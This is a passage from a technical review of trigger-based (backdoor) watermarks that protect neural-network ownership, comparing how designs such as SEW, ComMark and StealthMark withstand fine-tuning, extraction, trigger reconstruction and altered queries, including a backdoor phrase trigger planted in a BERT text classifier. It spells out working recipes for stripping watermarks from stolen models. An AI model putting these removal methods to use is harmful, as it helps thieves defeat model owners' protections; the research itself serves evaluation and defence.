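where η sets the size of the step, and p_target and p_rival are the probabilities that the network gives to the target label and to the most likely other label. The noise grows as long as the target label leads and settles where the two are equal. For a random 6×6 patch on CIFAR-10, this happened at 0.357. The same network lost track of ordinary images at 0.067, so it recognised the patch under noise five times as strong as it could handle in a photograph.

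To narrow this range, SEW adds a third group of images to the usual two:

minimise over θ: L(θ; D_task) + L(θ; D_trigger) + L(θ; D_altered)

The altered group consists of trigger samples with added noise and their true labels. The network might learn to classify a frog with the exact patch as "airplane" and a frog with a slightly different patch as "frog". Qiu and colleagues used 100 samples in each of the two trigger groups.

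When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, the altered triggers are so similar to the real one that their contradictory labels cut the watermark success rate to 53%. At 1.0, they are so different that the network learns little from them, and the tolerance only falls to 0.213. SEW therefore recalculates the noise every 100 training steps from what ordinary images can tolerate at that point. This reduced the tolerance to 0.036 with a success rate of 100%. Task accuracy was 92.8%, compared with 93.0% for the same patch without the altered triggers, and each epoch took about one second longer than the usual 73 seconds.

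The patch consists of 108 numbers, one for each of three colours in 36 pixels. Qiu and colleagues calculate that narrowing the tolerance tenfold shrinks the space of possible approximate triggers by a factor of more than 10¹⁰⁰. The geometry is correct, but this factor is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, because the attacker follows gradients instead of guessing patches at random.

### What survived reconstruction

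Qiu and colleagues ran the three later attacks on twelve kinds of watermark, using CIFAR-10 and the convolutional network VGG16. ISSBA, a backdoor method they used as a watermark, hides a different faint pattern in each image. "Perturbation" means images placed close to the decision boundary.

| Watermark | Trigger tolerance | Success rate after Neural Dehydration | After MOTH | After FeatureRE |
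|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entangled | 0.386 | 4.7% | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Noise | 0.368 | 3.7% | 22.0% | 4.0% |
| Random patch without SEW | 0.357 | 2.7% | 7.7% | 8.0% |
| Content | 0.351 | 4.0% | 6.3% | 16.7% |
| Unrelated | 0.270 | 4.7% | 53.7% | 7.3% |
| Perturbation | 0.224 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 32.0% |
| Exponential weighting | 0.114 | 88.7% | 62.7% | 97.7% |
| Margin-based | 0.106 | 23.0% | 37.3% | 98.3% |
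| Abstract | 0.066 | 14.7% | 76.3% | 97.0% |
| Signature pixels | 0.047 | 93.0% | 8.7% | 95.7% |
| ISSBA | 0.037 | 4.3% | 79.0% | 85.7% |
| Random patch with SEW | 0.036 | 98.7% | 97.7% | 98.3% |

The two random-patch rows are the best evidence that tolerance matters, because the networks differ only in the altered triggers. Across the other designs, tolerance and resistance to removal are less closely related. Against FeatureRE, every watermark with a tolerance below 0.12 kept a success rate of at least 85%, but so did the entangled watermark, which had the highest tolerance. ISSBA's tolerance is as low as SEW's, yet Neural Dehydration removed it. Exponential weighting tolerates three times as much noise as SEW and kept a success rate of 88.7%. Qiu and colleagues credit its resistance to its embedding method, which gives large weights exponentially more influence.

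The exponential-weighting result conflicts with the 7% that Lu and colleagues obtained with the same attack on ResNet-18. For signature pixels, the later study found 93% and the earlier one about 9%. The different networks may explain some of this, but the attack also lowered task accuracy less in the later study, by 1 point or less for these two watermarks compared with about 5 points in the earlier one. For SEW the loss was 0.6 points. A thief might accept losing several more points, and because Qiu and colleagues used the default settings, it is unclear how much of SEW would then survive.

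The pattern was similar on larger datasets. On CIFAR-100, SEW raised the success rate after Neural Dehydration from 15% to 91%, after MOTH from 42% to 86%, and after FeatureRE from 4% to 100%. On TinyImageNet, SEW kept the success rate at 99% or higher after all three attacks. The one exception to the pattern was FeatureRE on TinyImageNet, which had not harmed the ordinary patch either.

Qiu and colleagues also tried Neural Cleanse. It produced a pattern recognisably close to the trigger for the network with the ordinary patch, but for the SEW network its pattern resembled those from clean networks, presumably because natural shortcuts were now easier to find than the patch. Fine-tuning and pruning reduced SEW's success rate only at settings that also severely reduced task accuracy.

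They also applied SEW to text, with the phrase "I love watermarking" as the trigger. Tolerance fell from 0.104 to 0.042 in BERT, a language model trained to classify film reviews. SEW also made the phrase harder to detect with STRIP, a method that mixes a query with other texts and treats it as suspicious if the model's answer doesn't change. They did not try to remove the watermark from the text models.

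Besides making the trigger hard to find, an owner can resist unlearning by scrambling the weights so that the watermark and the task depend on the same ones, as *Hot-Swap MarkBoard* (2025) describes. An unlearning attack on such a network reduced its task accuracy to 0.12%. A pruning attack reduced it to 0.08%, while the owner could still read 99.9% of the watermark's bits. These results show that the standard attack does not work on scrambled weights, but an attacker who knows about the scrambling might first try to undo it.

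### Would a thief add noise to every query?

Qiu and colleagues also measured how easily noisy queries disable such a narrow trigger. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 reduced SEW's success rate from 100% to 15% and task accuracy from 93% to 63%. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise of this size typically changes a pixel by about 13 grey levels.

Few thieves would accept that loss, since the service would make about five times as many mistakes. The loss is also six times the five-point limit of Lukas and colleagues. However, 15% is almost no evidence of copying, because all the trigger samples share one patch and one label, and a ten-class network degraded by noise could easily return that label for 15% of them.

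The tolerance figures allow a rough estimate for milder noise. At 0.036, the target label scores the same on average as the strongest competing label, so perhaps half of the trigger samples would still produce it, enough to meet a 30% threshold. Linear interpolation between the two measured points gives a task accuracy of about 71% at that noise level, although the real curve probably falls more slowly at first. To escape detection, the thief would need noise somewhere between 0.036 and 0.05, which would still greatly reduce the model's accuracy.

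This calculation assumes that the thief does not change the weights. Warped queries lowered the network's accuracy, but Guo and colleagues recovered about half of the loss by fine-tuning the network on warped images. The same should be possible with noisy images. Fine-tuning on noisy images might also make the network recognise the patch under noise again, which would help the owner. Qiu and colleagues did not test noisy queries together with this fine-tuning. They offer the owner a setting that strengthens the noise on the altered triggers, which makes the watermark more resistant to noisy queries but possibly somewhat easier to reconstruct.

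### Attacks outside the SEW study

Noise is the only query change in the study, so SEW's resistance to JPEG compression, blurring, cropping and rotation is unknown. SEW's patch sits on the image much like the patches that Guo and colleagues disabled by warping, and the network is not trained to respond to a patch that has moved.

Qiu and colleagues exclude model extraction, arguing that anyone with enough data and computing power to train a copy would rather build their own model, and that people who download an open model already have its weights. Figures from Lu and colleagues partly support this. Their extracted copies had a task accuracy below 50% with 2% of the CIFAR-10 training data, and 82% to 87% with a third of it. But an attacker who can only query a service has no weights to modify, so extraction is the obvious choice. SEW would probably do badly against it, because the altered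 triggers teach the network to separate the patch from everything similar rather than entangle it with the task.

The study also doesn't test an attacker who adapts the search to SEW. Someone who knows that the trigger is a 6×6 patch with a single target label could restrict the mask to that size, start from many random patches and take smaller steps. *Gradient Shaping* notes that finding a narrow trigger requires these adjustments, which make the search slower but not impossible. For some other designs, an adaptive attacker can skip the search and generate similar triggers with the owner's own method, as Lee and colleagues did in their tests.

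## How is robustness against many attacks tested, and what did the tests find?

Designers usually test their own watermarks and choose which attacks to run. Lee and colleagues checked the papers that introduced 11 watermarks for tests against six attacks that already existed when those papers came out. One paper covered five of the attacks, another covered none, and the rest covered two or three. The results are hard to compare because a watermark that survived pruning in one paper might have failed against the extraction attack used in another.

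Two groups each tested many watermarks against a common set of attacks. Lee and colleagues published their comparison in 2021 and revised it in 2023. Lukas and colleagues published theirs in 2021 and included watermarks that an owner can read only from the model's weights.

### Ordinary and adaptive attacks on 55 networks

Lee and colleagues embedded each of 11 watermarks in networks for five datasets, giving 55 networks to attack. Besides query screening, they tried fine-tuning, extraction, pruning and two attacks in which the thief claims to own the model. In the fine-tuning attack, the thief trains the stolen network for ten more epochs on half of a test set and on extra images from another dataset, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 network. The stolen network labels the extra images. In the extraction attack, the thief trains a new network of the same design on the same data.

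They then repeated the fine-tuning, extraction and pruning with an adaptive attacker, who knows how the owner makes trigger samples but has none of them. This attacker trains an autoencoder to produce substitutes by minimising

L_ae(x, x′) + λ × ℓ(y, f(x′))

Here x is a source image, x′ is the autoencoder's version of it, f is the stolen network and y is a guess at the target label. The first term keeps x′ similar to the images the watermarking method uses. Against the Abstract design, for example, the attacker feeds in abstract pictures from the internet and keeps the output close to them. The second term pushes x′ towards an image that the network labels y. Since the attacker doesn't know the target label, they have to repeat the process for every class, which takes 3 to 12 minutes per class.

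For fine-tuning and extraction, the attacker gives the substitutes random other labels and adds them to the training images. For pruning, the attacker compares how the network's neurons respond to x and x′ and deletes the parameters with the largest differences. These are the watermark success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Watermark | Fine-tuning: ordinary | Fine-tuning: adaptive | Extraction: ordinary | Extraction: adaptive | Pruning: ordinary | Pruning: adaptive |
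|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 25% | 27% | 2% | 1% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise | 99% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Unrelated | 99% | 17% | 95% | 9% | 100% | 91% |
| Abstract | 60% | 54% | 24% | 27% | 100% | 97% |
| Perturbation | 24% | 12% | 8% | 16% | 100% | 97% |
| BlindMark | 20% | 21% | 13% | 13% | 99% | 98% |
| Exponential weighting | 1% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 100% | 98% |

The Unrelated design looked strongest at first, with a success rate above 92% on all five datasets after ordinary fine-tuning. Adaptive fine-tuning reduced that rate to 33% on MNIST, 17% on CIFAR-10 and 16% on TinyImageNet. It also reduced the rate to 0% on CIFAR-100, but Lee and colleagues did not count this as a successful attack because the model lost more than the 5% of task accuracy they allowed.

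Knowing the watermarking method did not always help an attacker remove the watermark. On GTSRB, ordinary fine-tuning cut the Content design's success rate to 0.4%, but adaptive fine-tuning left it at 54%. On CIFAR-100, ordinary fine-tuning cut it to 13% and adaptive fine-tuning left it at 75%. Lee and colleagues found that their autoencoders imitated noise well but reproduced inserted content poorly. An adaptive attack that uses poor imitations of the triggers can evidently be weaker than ordinary fine-tuning, so a tester has to run both and report the lower success rate.

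On GTSRB, adaptive fine-tuning also appeared to fail against the Unrelated design, which kept a success rate of 99.8%. When Lee and colleagues left out the extra CIFAR-100 photographs, the rate dropped to 0% with no loss of task accuracy. The photographs probably strengthen this particular watermark. Like the unrelated trigger images, they don't resemble the traffic signs the network was built to classify, so the marked network may well give some of them the target label. Fine-tuning on those labels would then reinforce the watermark.

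Pruning was the weakest of the three removal attacks. After the ordinary version, which deletes the smallest weights, only seven of the 55 networks had a watermark success rate of 80% or lower and were still accurate. Even that count overstates the attack's effect, because three of the seven carried entangled watermarks whose success rates were only 16%, 61% and 63% beforehand, and pruning raised two of those rates. The adaptive version did more damage in a few cases, such as on GTSRB, where it reduced the Noise design's success rate from 100% to 0.3%.

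### What counts as a broken watermark

In their overall tally, Lee and colleagues counted a watermark as lost if its success rate fell below 80%. By that standard, ordinary fine-tuning broke the watermarks in 36 of the 55 networks. With a threshold of 10%, it broke them in 19.

Under the higher threshold, a watermark can count as broken even when the owner would still have overwhelming evidence of copying. This happened to the Abstract watermark on CIFAR-10, which still had a success rate of 60% after ordinary fine-tuning. With 100 trigger samples and random labels, that rate is about 17 standard deviations above what an unmarked ten-class network should score.

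The outcome also depended heavily on the dataset. Each dataset has 99 combinations of watermark and attack if the three adaptive attacks are counted separately. With the 80% threshold, the attack succeeded in 72 of these combinations on MNIST, 67 on GTSRB and 55 on CIFAR-10, but only 19 on TinyImageNet and 14 on CIFAR-100. Lee and colleagues explain that attacks on networks with many classes usually reduce task accuracy by more than 5%. Unrelated was the most robust watermark, although five of the nine attacks broke it on MNIST.

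Lee and colleagues also asked why some watermarks resisted ordinary fine-tuning better than others. On CIFAR-10, the trigger samples of the Noise and Unrelated designs lay further from the decision boundary than those of two weaker designs. The researchers also credit the single target label that Noise and Unrelated use, and recommend it to owners. The single label can't be the whole explanation, since the Content design as IBM described it also has one and did much worse.

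### When the thief claims the model

In an ownership piracy attack, the thief trains a second watermark into the stolen model. In an ambiguity attack, the thief leaves the model unchanged and slightly alters ordinary images until the model gives them the labels the thief chose. Earlier papers ran these attacks on models that still carried the owner's watermark.

Lee and colleagues consider that a poor test because a judge could ask both sides for an accurate model without any watermark. Only the owner should have one, saved from before the watermark was embedded. An owner who embedded the watermark from the start of training would have to train an unmarked model for this purpose. They therefore had the thief copy the model to remove the owner's watermark before making the false claim. After piracy, the thief's watermark was clearly stronger than the owner's in 24 of the 55 networks, and in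 21 of them the gap was at least 60 percentage points. After the ambiguity attack, the thief's watermark was stronger by at least 20 points in 23 networks.

### A game between owner and thief

Lukas and colleagues began with a stricter definition of success, which they wrote as a game:

1. Someone trains two accurate models, M and M₀, and gives M to the owner.
2. The owner embeds a watermark in M.
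3. The attacker turns the marked model into a new model, M₁.
4. A coin toss decides whether the owner receives M₀ or M₁ to test.
5. The attacker wins if the owner's test identifies the model correctly with a probability of at most 1/2 + ε.

Here ε is a small allowance. Including the innocent model M₀ prevents an owner from winning by accusing everybody. M₁ must also be nearly as accurate as the marked model, and in the experiments the attacker could lower accuracy by at most five percentage points.

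The owner's test needs a decision threshold, but the papers behind the watermarks did not provide a usable one. Lukas and colleagues therefore generated 100 sets of 100 trigger samples for each watermark (or 100-bit messages for watermarks stored in the weights) and tried them on 30 unmarked CIFAR-10 networks and 20 unmarked ImageNet networks. They fitted a normal distribution to the results and set the threshold at a level that an unmarked network should exceed 5% of the time:

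| Watermark | Threshold on CIFAR-10 | Threshold on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 7.2% | 0.2% |
| Noise | 48.7% | 2.3% |
| Unrelated | 14.9% | 0.7% |
| Abstract | 15.0% | 0.7% |
| Entangled | 5.2% | 16.4% |
| Perturbation | 53.3% | 71.6% |

The Abstract threshold on CIFAR-10 agrees with theory. In a normal distribution with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 3%, the top 5% starts at 10 + 1.645 × 3 = 14.9%. The Noise threshold is much higher, probably because an unmarked network tends to give all strongly noisy images the same label, so the matches are not independent. That label is far less likely to be the target label on ImageNet because ImageNet has many classes.

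The method works less well at the very low ImageNet thresholds. With 100 trigger samples, a single match gives a success rate of 1%, which is above the Abstract threshold of 0.7%. An unmarked network that matches each random label with probability 1/1,000 has about a 9.5% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰) of producing at least one match, nearly twice the intended error rate.

A low threshold also makes removal harder, so a successful attack in this study leaves very little of the watermark. The 80% threshold in the tally by Lee and colleagues makes removal easier, so an attack can count as successful even if much of the watermark remains.

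### Choosing the settings on both sides

A weak result can come from a badly tuned attack or a badly tuned watermark. Lukas and colleagues therefore tried several settings for both and treated the choice as a zero-sum game, in which whatever one side gains the other loses. The attacker's payoff is zero if the attack fails. If it succeeds, the payoff V is the task accuracy of the resulting model, and the owner chooses settings d to

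minimise over d: max over attack settings a of V(d, a)

Suppose the best attack on a strong noise trigger produces a model with 93% accuracy, and the best attack on a fainter trigger produces one with 91%. The owner then chooses the fainter trigger. A watermark counts as robust only if some setting reduces the attacker's best payoff to zero.

The formula used by Lukas and colleagues gives the outcome when the owner chooses first and the attacker responds, as happens in a real theft. They call this outcome a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side gains by switching, but the formula does not guarantee one. It also assumes, less realistically, that the attacker knows the payoffs. A thief without the trigger samples cannot measure which setting removes the watermark, and might stop too early or damage the model more than necessary.

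### Which attacks removed which watermarks

The study covered 29 attacks on 11 watermarks. Attackers who modified the weights had a third of the training images. Most of those who trained copies had all of the images, but not the original labels. The table shows some of the results for five trigger-based watermarks, first on CIFAR-10 and then on ImageNet. "Kept" includes attacks that failed because they reduced task accuracy too much.

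| Attack | Content | Noise | Unrelated | Abstract | Entangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the weights, then fine-tuning | removed / kept | kept / kept | kept / kept | removed / removed | removed / kept |
| Neural Cleanse with unlearning | kept / kept | kept / kept | kept / kept | kept / kept | kept / kept |
| Copying with images from another domain | kept / kept | kept / kept | kept / kept | kept / kept | kept / kept |
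| Copying with the original images | removed / removed | removed / removed | removed / removed | removed / removed | kept / kept |
| The same, with a different architecture | removed / removed | removed / removed | removed / removed | removed / removed | removed / kept |
| Transfer learning | removed / removed | removed / kept | removed / removed | removed / removed | removed / removed |

No watermark resisted every attack. On CIFAR-10, the best attack on each watermark lowered task accuracy by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by three points for the entangled watermark and by at most two for the others.

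In transfer learning, the attacker starts from a network that someone else has trained for a different task. Lukas and colleagues took a public network trained on Open Images, a large photograph collection, replaced its last layer, and trained it for five epochs on images labelled by the stolen, watermarked network. Copying normally starts from random weights, but the public network could already recognise edges, textures and shapes. Lukas and colleagues suspect that the entangled watermark depends on such low-level features, which the copy gets from the public network instead of the watermarked one.

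Transfer learning also reduced the resources needed to copy a model. On CIFAR-10 it needed about 5,000 images, compared with about 20,000 for a copy trained from scratch. On ImageNet both methods needed at least 500,000 images, but transfer learning cut the time on one graphics card from about 100 hours to 23, and the cost from $43 to about $10 at the prices of the time. A thief would find it harder to collect half a million suitable images than to pay for the computation.

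On ImageNet, no single attack removed all 11 watermarks. Noise was one of those that survived transfer learning. Lukas and colleagues then combined transfer learning with label smoothing, which mixes each label with an equal share for every class:

new label = 0.7 × label from the network + 0.3 / K

where K is the number of classes. This discourages the network from being very confident in any answer. The combination removed all 11 watermarks on both datasets, so an attacker can use it without knowing which method the owner chose. Lukas and colleagues report that transfer learning alone was enough on CIFAR-10, but their detailed results show one watermark, DAWN, surviving it there.

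Unlike the other watermarks, DAWN has the owner's service return a wrong label for 1% or 2% of queries and record which ones, so that anyone who trains a copy on its answers also trains it on the wrong labels. Lukas and colleagues attacked DAWN by submitting three slightly altered versions of every image and averaging the answers. They also found an adaptive attack on DeepSigns, a watermark whose message is read from the activity of a layer's neurons. Rearranging the neurons takes almost no effort and scrambles the message without changing any of the model's answers.

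### Why the two studies disagree about unrelated images

Lee and colleagues found that the Unrelated watermark survived ordinary copying almost intact on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10, with success rates of 95% to 100%. But in tests by Lukas and colleagues, ordinary copying removed the same kind of watermark on both of their datasets.

The queries probably explain the difference. Lee and colleagues included many images from other datasets. The marked network may have given some of these images the target label, and the copy may have learned it from them. Lukas and colleagues used only images of the kind the network was made for. When they copied CIFAR-10 networks with images from another domain, almost all the watermarks survived. A thief who has images of the kind the network was made for can therefore remove a watermark that seemed very robust when tested with other images.

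### Why surviving a list of attacks proves little

Let s(a) be the watermark success rate after attack a. An owner would like to know

true robustness = min over all affordable attacks a of s(a)

where an affordable attack is one that leaves the model accurate and fits the thief's data and budget. An experiment gives

measured robustness = min over tested attacks a of s(a)

Tests cover only some of the attacks an adversary could feasibly carry out, so the measured robustness is an upper bound on the true robustness. Testing another attack can only lower this bound or leave it unchanged.

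In the original paper, IBM tested the Noise watermark against fine-tuning and pruning but not extraction. When Lee and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, its success rate was still 99% after ordinary fine-tuning and 100% after pruning, but only 4% after extraction.

A mathematical proof can provide a lower bound, but only for the attacks it covers. For example, the proof for the robot watermark GuardVLA covers fine-tuning that moves the weights less than a certain distance, but a thief could move them further.

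### What a convincing test needs

The failures in these studies suggest six requirements for a robustness test:

1. Increase the strength of each attack until the model loses too much task accuracy, and report both accuracy and success rate along the way. Lee and colleagues broke six of their 11 watermarks with types of attack that the original papers had already tried, which suggests that the earlier attacks were too weak.
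2. Include attackers who know the method, and attackers who combine several steps. Ordinary attacks should stay in the test because a badly built adaptive attack can do worse.
3. Keep some attacks out of the watermark's training. As the tests by Guo and colleagues showed, training on the attacker's own distortion protects a watermark far better than training on a different one.
4. Measure the decision threshold on unmarked models, including unmarked models that have gone through the same attack. Damage to a network can make it return one label far too often.
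5. Count a watermark as surviving only if the stolen model is still useful. Lukas and colleagues add that accuracy should be checked class by class, since an ImageNet network can forget a whole class and lose only about 0.1% of its overall accuracy.
6. State how many images the attacker has, where they come from and who labelled them. Lukas and colleagues also recommend testing on both small and large images and on a dataset with many classes.

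The fourth and fifth requirements matter most when a copy is poor. Yang and colleagues report a copied traffic-sign network that returned the target label for all of ComMark's trigger samples but classified only 3.7% of ordinary signs correctly. A network that gave every image the target label could score about the same, so the 100% success rate is not evidence that the watermark passed to a useful copy.

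### What recent papers tested

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still cover very different attacks. *StealthMark* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) protects medical segmentation models, which mark the pixels of a scan that belong to an organ or a tumour. Such a model calculates a probability for every pixel, and a cut-off turns these probabilities into a mask. When the trigger is present, the watermarked model raises the lowest background probabilities from 0 to about 0.05. The mask stays the same, but a simple classifier can detect the difference. The owner's software then displays the result as a QR code.

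| Watermark | Attacks tested | Important attacks missing or too weak |
|---|---|---|
| ComMark (2025) | 11 query changes; fine-tuning of the last layer; pruning; lower precision; extraction with other images and architectures; two anomaly detectors | Fine-tuning of all layers in the main image tests; an attacker who knows that compression is the trigger |
| SEW (2026) | Noisy queries; fine-tuning; pruning; four methods of reconstructing the trigger | Other query changes; extraction; a search adapted to narrow triggers |
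| StealthMark (2026) | Pruning of up to 50% of the weights; five epochs of fine-tuning | Extraction; an attacker who hides the probabilities |
| GuardVLA (2026) | Fine-tuning on other robot tasks; 4-bit precision; distillation; fine-tuning by an attacker who has the owner's detector | A copy trained from different starting weights; stronger adaptive fine-tuning |

ComMark has the broadest test coverage of the four, but its query-change results don't fully meet the third requirement. Yang and colleagues trained it on ten kinds of altered image and tested it on 11, apparently including the same ten. They also trained it without the altered images, and those results better indicate how well the watermark withstands unfamiliar changes. The tests of SEW and GuardVLA included sophisticated attacks on the weights, but they reveal little about copies that a thief trains from scratch.

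The StealthMark tests show why choosing a threshold requires unmarked examples. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned three marked models on a quarter of the training data. The success rate fell from 98% to 72% for SAM, a large general-purpose segmentation model, and from 89% to 70% for nnUNet, a widely used medical one. These rates are hard to judge without knowing what a model without a watermark would score. In another test, Yu and colleagues made the change in probability almost zero, and the success rate was 50.7%. This suggests that guessing scores about 50%, so fine-tuning removed about half of SAM's and nnUNet's advantage over chance.

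The false alarm rate also depended strongly on the trigger. Yu and colleagues ran their detector on clean colonoscopy images, which often have dark edges or printed text. The rate was 43% to 56% when the trigger was a black edge. When it was a coloured patch, the rate was about 15% for two of the models and almost zero for SAM.

A thief could attack StealthMark without changing the weights, by returning only the finished mask and not the probabilities. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this would make verification impossible, but argue that many medical services provide probabilities because doctors need to adjust the cut-off. However, a thief whose customers only want masks would lose nothing by hiding the probabilities.

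### The MPAI standard

MPAI, an organisation that develops standards for AI-based data coding, has a standard for tracing neural networks. Anyone who wants a new method included must supply a description detailed enough for an expert to implement the method, documented software, the training strategy and parameters, and any extra data it needs. These requirements help others repeat a test, but the proposer does not have to run a particular set of attacks.

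The standard's evaluation chapter measures a method's robustness, its effect on the model's performance and the computing resources it needs. It tests a trigger-based watermark on two image classifiers, VGG16 and the much smaller ResNet8, with a decision threshold of 40%. At the setting used for the robustness tests, the watermark changed the accuracy of both networks by 7%. Embedding it lengthened training by 63% on average.

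The tests attacked this watermark by adding random noise to the weights, fine-tuning the networks, lowering the precision of the weights and pruning them. Ten more epochs of training left the watermark's success rate at 100% and did not measurably change the networks' performance, so the fine-tuning was very gentle. With the weights stored in 4 bits, the success rate was 99% for VGG16 and 54% for ResNet8. Under the harshest settings, the watermark fell below the threshold, although the text accompanying some of the results describes it as successfully retrieved throughout. Pruning half of ResNet8's weights, for example, reduced the success rate to 30%, but it also raised the network's error by 161%, so a thief would have little reason to want the model.

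The chapter also mentions overwriting with another watermark but gives no result for the trigger-based method. It does not test altered queries, extraction or adaptive attackers. Its tests can show whether a watermark survives routine compression and further training by a legitimate user, but a thief can use much stronger attacks.

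## Why does a fixed trigger resist some attacks and not others?

The same trigger can withstand one attack almost perfectly and fail completely against another. Yang and colleagues found this even among attacks that only alter queries. They tested 11 alterations on CIFAR-10 networks with six earlier watermarks (Abstract, Content, Noise, BlindMark, MEA-Defender and the margin-based watermark), and each watermark withstood only some of them. Noise, for example, survived cropping and rotation but not added Gaussian noise or JPEG compression.

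The owner chooses a trigger before training, and that choice determines where the signal lies in the image. This seems to explain much of the trigger's strength and weakness.

### Noise across the whole image

A noise trigger covers the whole image, so most of it survives cropping, which removes only the edges. A network that still returns the target label after a rotation has more likely learned the texture of the noise, which rotation hardly changes, than memorised one exact pattern. If it had memorised the pattern, moving the image by a single pixel would spoil the match, because neighbouring values in such noise are unrelated. On a CIFAR-10 image, the correlation between the pattern and its shifted copy would typically be about 0.02.

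JPEG compression directly degrades the fine texture of a Gaussian-noise trigger. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, so about 84% of its energy lies outside the ten lowest of the 64 frequencies in a JPEG block, and JPEG stores those higher frequencies least precisely. Smoothing also suppresses fine detail, and Lukas and colleagues found that it removed the Noise watermark on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

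The failure under added noise fits this account less well. The trigger noise in Yang and colleagues' comparison changed pixels by about 17 grey levels. Added noise of the same strength should hardly disturb a network that recognised the exact pattern, because the network could average over all 3,072 values in the image, and a network that recognised noise in general should respond to the noisier image in the same way. The result would make sense if the network had learned noise of a particular strength, since two independent noises of 17 levels combine to 24, but Yang and colleagues did not test this. However, Qiu and colleagues found that the Noise trigger tolerated more Gaussian noise than almost any other trigger they measured, so the weakness may depend on how the owner generates the noise and trains the network.

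### A patch in a fixed place

If the location of the signal matters, a small solid patch should behave in the opposite way, withstanding noise but being vulnerable to anything that moves it. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) tested this on CIFAR-10 networks with backdoors in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*. They call a trigger static if it has the same appearance and position in training and in use. Their trigger was a 3×3 pattern of black and grey pixels in the bottom right corner.

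In tests that changed one property of the trigger at a time, moving the pattern by two or three pixels reduced its success rate from 100% to below 50%. Making the grey pixels darker also reduced it sharply, but making them brighter had no effect, so a trigger can tolerate a change in brightness in one direction but not the other.

They then changed whole images. The table gives results for ResNet-34, with white pixels in place of the grey ones. The faint patch has 20% opacity, and the last column is for a faint symmetrical pattern. Task accuracy is for the network with the solid patch.

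| Query change | Task accuracy | Solid patch | Faint patch | Symmetrical pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Mirroring | 93.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |
| Shrinking by 2 pixels, random padding | – | 14.9% | 18.2% | 24.2% |
| Shrinking by 4 pixels, random padding | 91.4% | 1.5% | 1.8% | 4.8% |
| Noise of 10 grey levels | 79.8% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| Noise of 20 grey levels | 36.4% | 100% | 99.5% | 99.6% |
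| Random brightness change of up to 40% | 93.4% | 100% | 98.4% | 92.6% |

The patch survives even noise that ruins the classifier, but mirroring disables it while lowering accuracy by half a percentage point. The results for shrinking roughly match the chance that the patch stays in its corner. An image that is 2 pixels smaller can sit in 9 places within the frame, and one that is 4 pixels smaller can sit in 25. If all positions are equally likely, the patch stays in its corner 11% of the time in the first case and 4% in the second.

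The training procedure helps to explain why position matters so much. Li and colleagues randomly cropped the ordinary images before adding the patch, so the training images showed objects in many positions but the patch in only one. They also mapped which pixels most influenced the network's output. These were mainly in the patch in the original trigger images, but mainly in the object after shrinking, so the network was apparently no longer responding to the patch.

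These results show that a query change that takes little computation can disable a visible trigger without retraining the network. Lukas and colleagues also tested mirroring, but they name only smoothing and reconstruction as effective against trigger-based watermarks on CIFAR-10. The difference may come from training, because an owner who mirrors or crops the trigger samples along with the other images unintentionally makes the trigger more tolerant of those changes. If a service always mirrors its queries, the owner can also submit mirrored trigger samples, which the service then flips back to their original orientation.

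A pattern spread over the whole image can still be vulnerable to geometric changes. Li and colleagues also used a universal adversarial perturbation as the trigger, a single pattern calculated to make a network misclassify most images. Mirroring cut its success rate from 100% to 0.7% on ResNet-34 and 3.6% on another network. The perturbation has a definite arrangement, whereas the Noise design can survive rotation if the network has learned only its texture. Neural Cleanse left the perturbation's success rate at 100% but reduced the small patch's to below 1%.

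### Unrelated images and wrong labels

When the trigger is an unrelated image, such as a handwritten "1" among photographs, the whole image carries the signal. Warping CIFAR-10 images and relighting larger ones both left this design with a success rate of 12% or less, even though a mirrored or slightly bent "1" still looks nothing like a photograph. The networks had evidently learned to recognize something more specific than an image that isn't a photograph.

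The labels may determine how closely a query must match the original trigger image. In measurements by Qiu and colleagues, unrelated images with a single target label tolerated about four times as much noise as abstract pictures with individual labels. A network has to tell the abstract pictures apart to give them different labels, which could leave less room for each one to vary. But the two designs also use different pictures, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the labels.

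An ordinary photograph used as a trigger with a wrong label has no added pattern that a query change could damage. However, the network may return the true label for the altered photograph because it resembles ordinary images of its true class. Training on the ordinary task encourages this by teaching the network to give an object the same label when it shifts slightly in the image.

Margin-based training makes the wrong label hold for small changes to the pixels, but a small movement can change many pixels considerably. If pixel values have a standard deviation of σ and neighbouring pixels have a correlation of ρ, moving the image by one pixel changes each value by about

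σ√(2(1 − ρ))

With σ = 0.25 and ρ = 0.9, which are plausible values for small photographs, the change is 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qiu and colleagues found that the margin-based watermark could tolerate at most about this much noise. The comparison is rough, since a network may react differently to movement and to noise. Yang and colleagues describe this watermark's robustness as poor, but their assessment also covers copying and attacks on the weights, so it does not confirm the prediction about movement.

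### What each design choice protects and exposes

Comparisons between complete designs show which watermark did better, but rarely why, because the designs differ in several properties at once. Experiments that vary a single property give stronger evidence about why. The last column of the table distinguishes these two kinds of evidence.

| Choice | Helps against | Exposes the watermark to | Evidence |
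|---|---|---|---|
| Small pattern in a fixed position | Noise, brightness changes | Shifting, mirroring, reconstruction | Li and colleagues varied position alone |
| Fixed pattern across the image | Searches for a small patch | Mirroring, shrinking | Direct test of one such pattern |
| Signal in fine detail | Human inspection | JPEG, blurring, screening by frequency | Direct tests; the effect of JPEG also follows from its arithmetic |
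| Images far from the ordinary data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Screening, copying with ordinary images | Mainly comparisons between designs |
| Strong, visible signal | Noise, coarser pixel values | Human inspection, changes aimed at the trigger | Mainly comparisons between designs; Li and colleagues varied brightness alone |
| One shared pattern and label | Fine-tuning | Reconstruction | Ngo and colleagues varied the labels for fine-tuning; comparisons between designs for reconstruction |

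### Why small patches contain high frequencies

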